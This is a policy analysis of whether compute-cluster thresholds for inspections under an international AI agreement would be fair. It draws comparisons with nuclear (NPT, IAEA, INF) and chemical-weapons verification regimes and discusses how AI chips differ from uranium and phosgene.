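Only the United States, China and Malaysia have a documented cluster of at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. If inspections started at that size, American and Chinese companies could reasonably complain that inspectors would visit their data centers but not those of their competitors in Germany or Japan. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect on-site inspections to raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty, and say that a government's willingness to accept them depends on how much it distrusts the other parties and how seriously it takes the risks of AI.

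The NPT had the reverse problem. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would learn their industrial secrets while companies in the nuclear-weapon states escaped inspection. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian facilities to the IAEA, and all five nuclear-weapon states eventually made such voluntary offers. These offers reduced the inequality but did not remove it, because the IAEA still inspects only selected facilities in those states.

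States below a high threshold would object that the powerful states were governing themselves. India has long refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considers the division between five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else discriminatory. A high AI threshold would at least place the duties on the strongest states, but if those states also wrote the rules and inspected only each other, other governments would have to trust the results they reported.

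Under a 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. They argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. An AI treaty could therefore answer much of the complaint that it is a club by using international inspectors, even if only three states had anything to inspect.

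A low threshold is appealing because it treats every state alike, which is a familiar demand in nuclear diplomacy. In September 2026 the IAEA's General Conference adopted an Egyptian resolution on applying safeguards to all nuclear facilities in the Middle East. Egypt wanted this for every country in the region "without exception", according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026). Israel, the one state there outside the NPT, accepts safeguards only on specific items.

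Routine inspection under a common rule also implies no accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any party to demand a challenge inspection of another, but no party has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that states hesitate to accuse a violator with a powerful patron, and propose automatic triggers. A threshold is such a trigger for declared sites, because crossing it leads to a visit without any state having to allege a violation.

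But equal treatment would send most inspectors to places with little computing power. Of the OPCW's 200 planned industry inspections, 130 were at plants making other organic chemicals, the least dangerous group. Baker and colleagues' proposal avoids this problem by excluding small AI activity, while Scher and colleagues accept it in order to catch small forbidden runs.

### Does one rule for all avoid discrimination?

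Defenders of a threshold can point out that it applies the same number to every state and that, unlike under the NPT, a government can get off the list by changing what it has, but these points don't settle whether the rule is fair.

In September 2025, a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents per cluster would have triggered inspections in Switzerland because of its Alps supercomputer, but not in Japan, whose nine known clusters together had more than one and a half times as much computing power as Alps. This difference is defensible if a single large cluster is much better for training a dangerous model than nine small ones, but not if developers can easily spread a training run across sites, as Harack and colleagues assume.

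Limits on the number of visits can also favour the largest states. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants together, the Chemical Weapons Convention caps a state's yearly inspections at:

3 + 5% of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's formula, a state with 20 sites can receive four visits, one for every five sites, while a state with 1,000 sites can receive 20, one for every 50. Although it is the same for every state, the formula favors states with more sites. National law can weaken a uniform rule further. The American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

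The IAEA handles differences between states more openly. So far, it has estimated how long each of 45 states would need to make material for a weapon by every plausible route. It calls a route "near term" if it would take two years or less, and it inspects the shorter and more sensitive routes more often. The IAEA maintains that such technical criteria let it "differentiate between States without discrimination".

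If the criterion were applied to AI, every cluster above the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft would count as near term, because a cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. A site with 10,000 H100s could do so in 28 hours. Inspectors could put both under the same rule but visit the second much more often, which is a better compromise than one threshold for everything. The drawback is that officials would have discretion over how often to visit, and governments would dispute their estimates, whereas they would not dispute a count of chips.

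A uniform AI threshold is therefore fair only if it is set according to the danger and inspectors can check the states below it. Fairness also depends on who can change the threshold. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, only the United States and China could do so, and neither would be among the states added to the list.

### How chips differ from uranium and phosgene

Nuclear material and many of the listed chemicals also have peaceful uses, but inspectors can tell a good deal about the potential weapon from the quantity of either. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed for one bomb, and that figure stays steady because it depends on physics. Nobody knows the equivalent number of chips. The same cluster, at the same size, can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons.

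Chemical companies have admitted international inspectors for almost thirty years, so private ownership is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Cloud data centers add a new difficulty because they can change customers in minutes and their operators owe each customer confidentiality, whereas a phosgene plant makes phosgene for one operator under one licence. Inspectors can also swab a nuclear site for particles after the material has gone, but chips leave no residue, so once they are removed, inspectors have only the records.

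The greatest difference between chemicals and AI is the speed of change. The chemical rules of 1997 still largely work, and yearly declarations are frequent enough for them. The UK government submitted its declaration of 2024 activities on 18 March 2025, when the oldest information in it was over 14 months old. At recent growth rates, the world's stock of AI computing power would roughly triple in that time.
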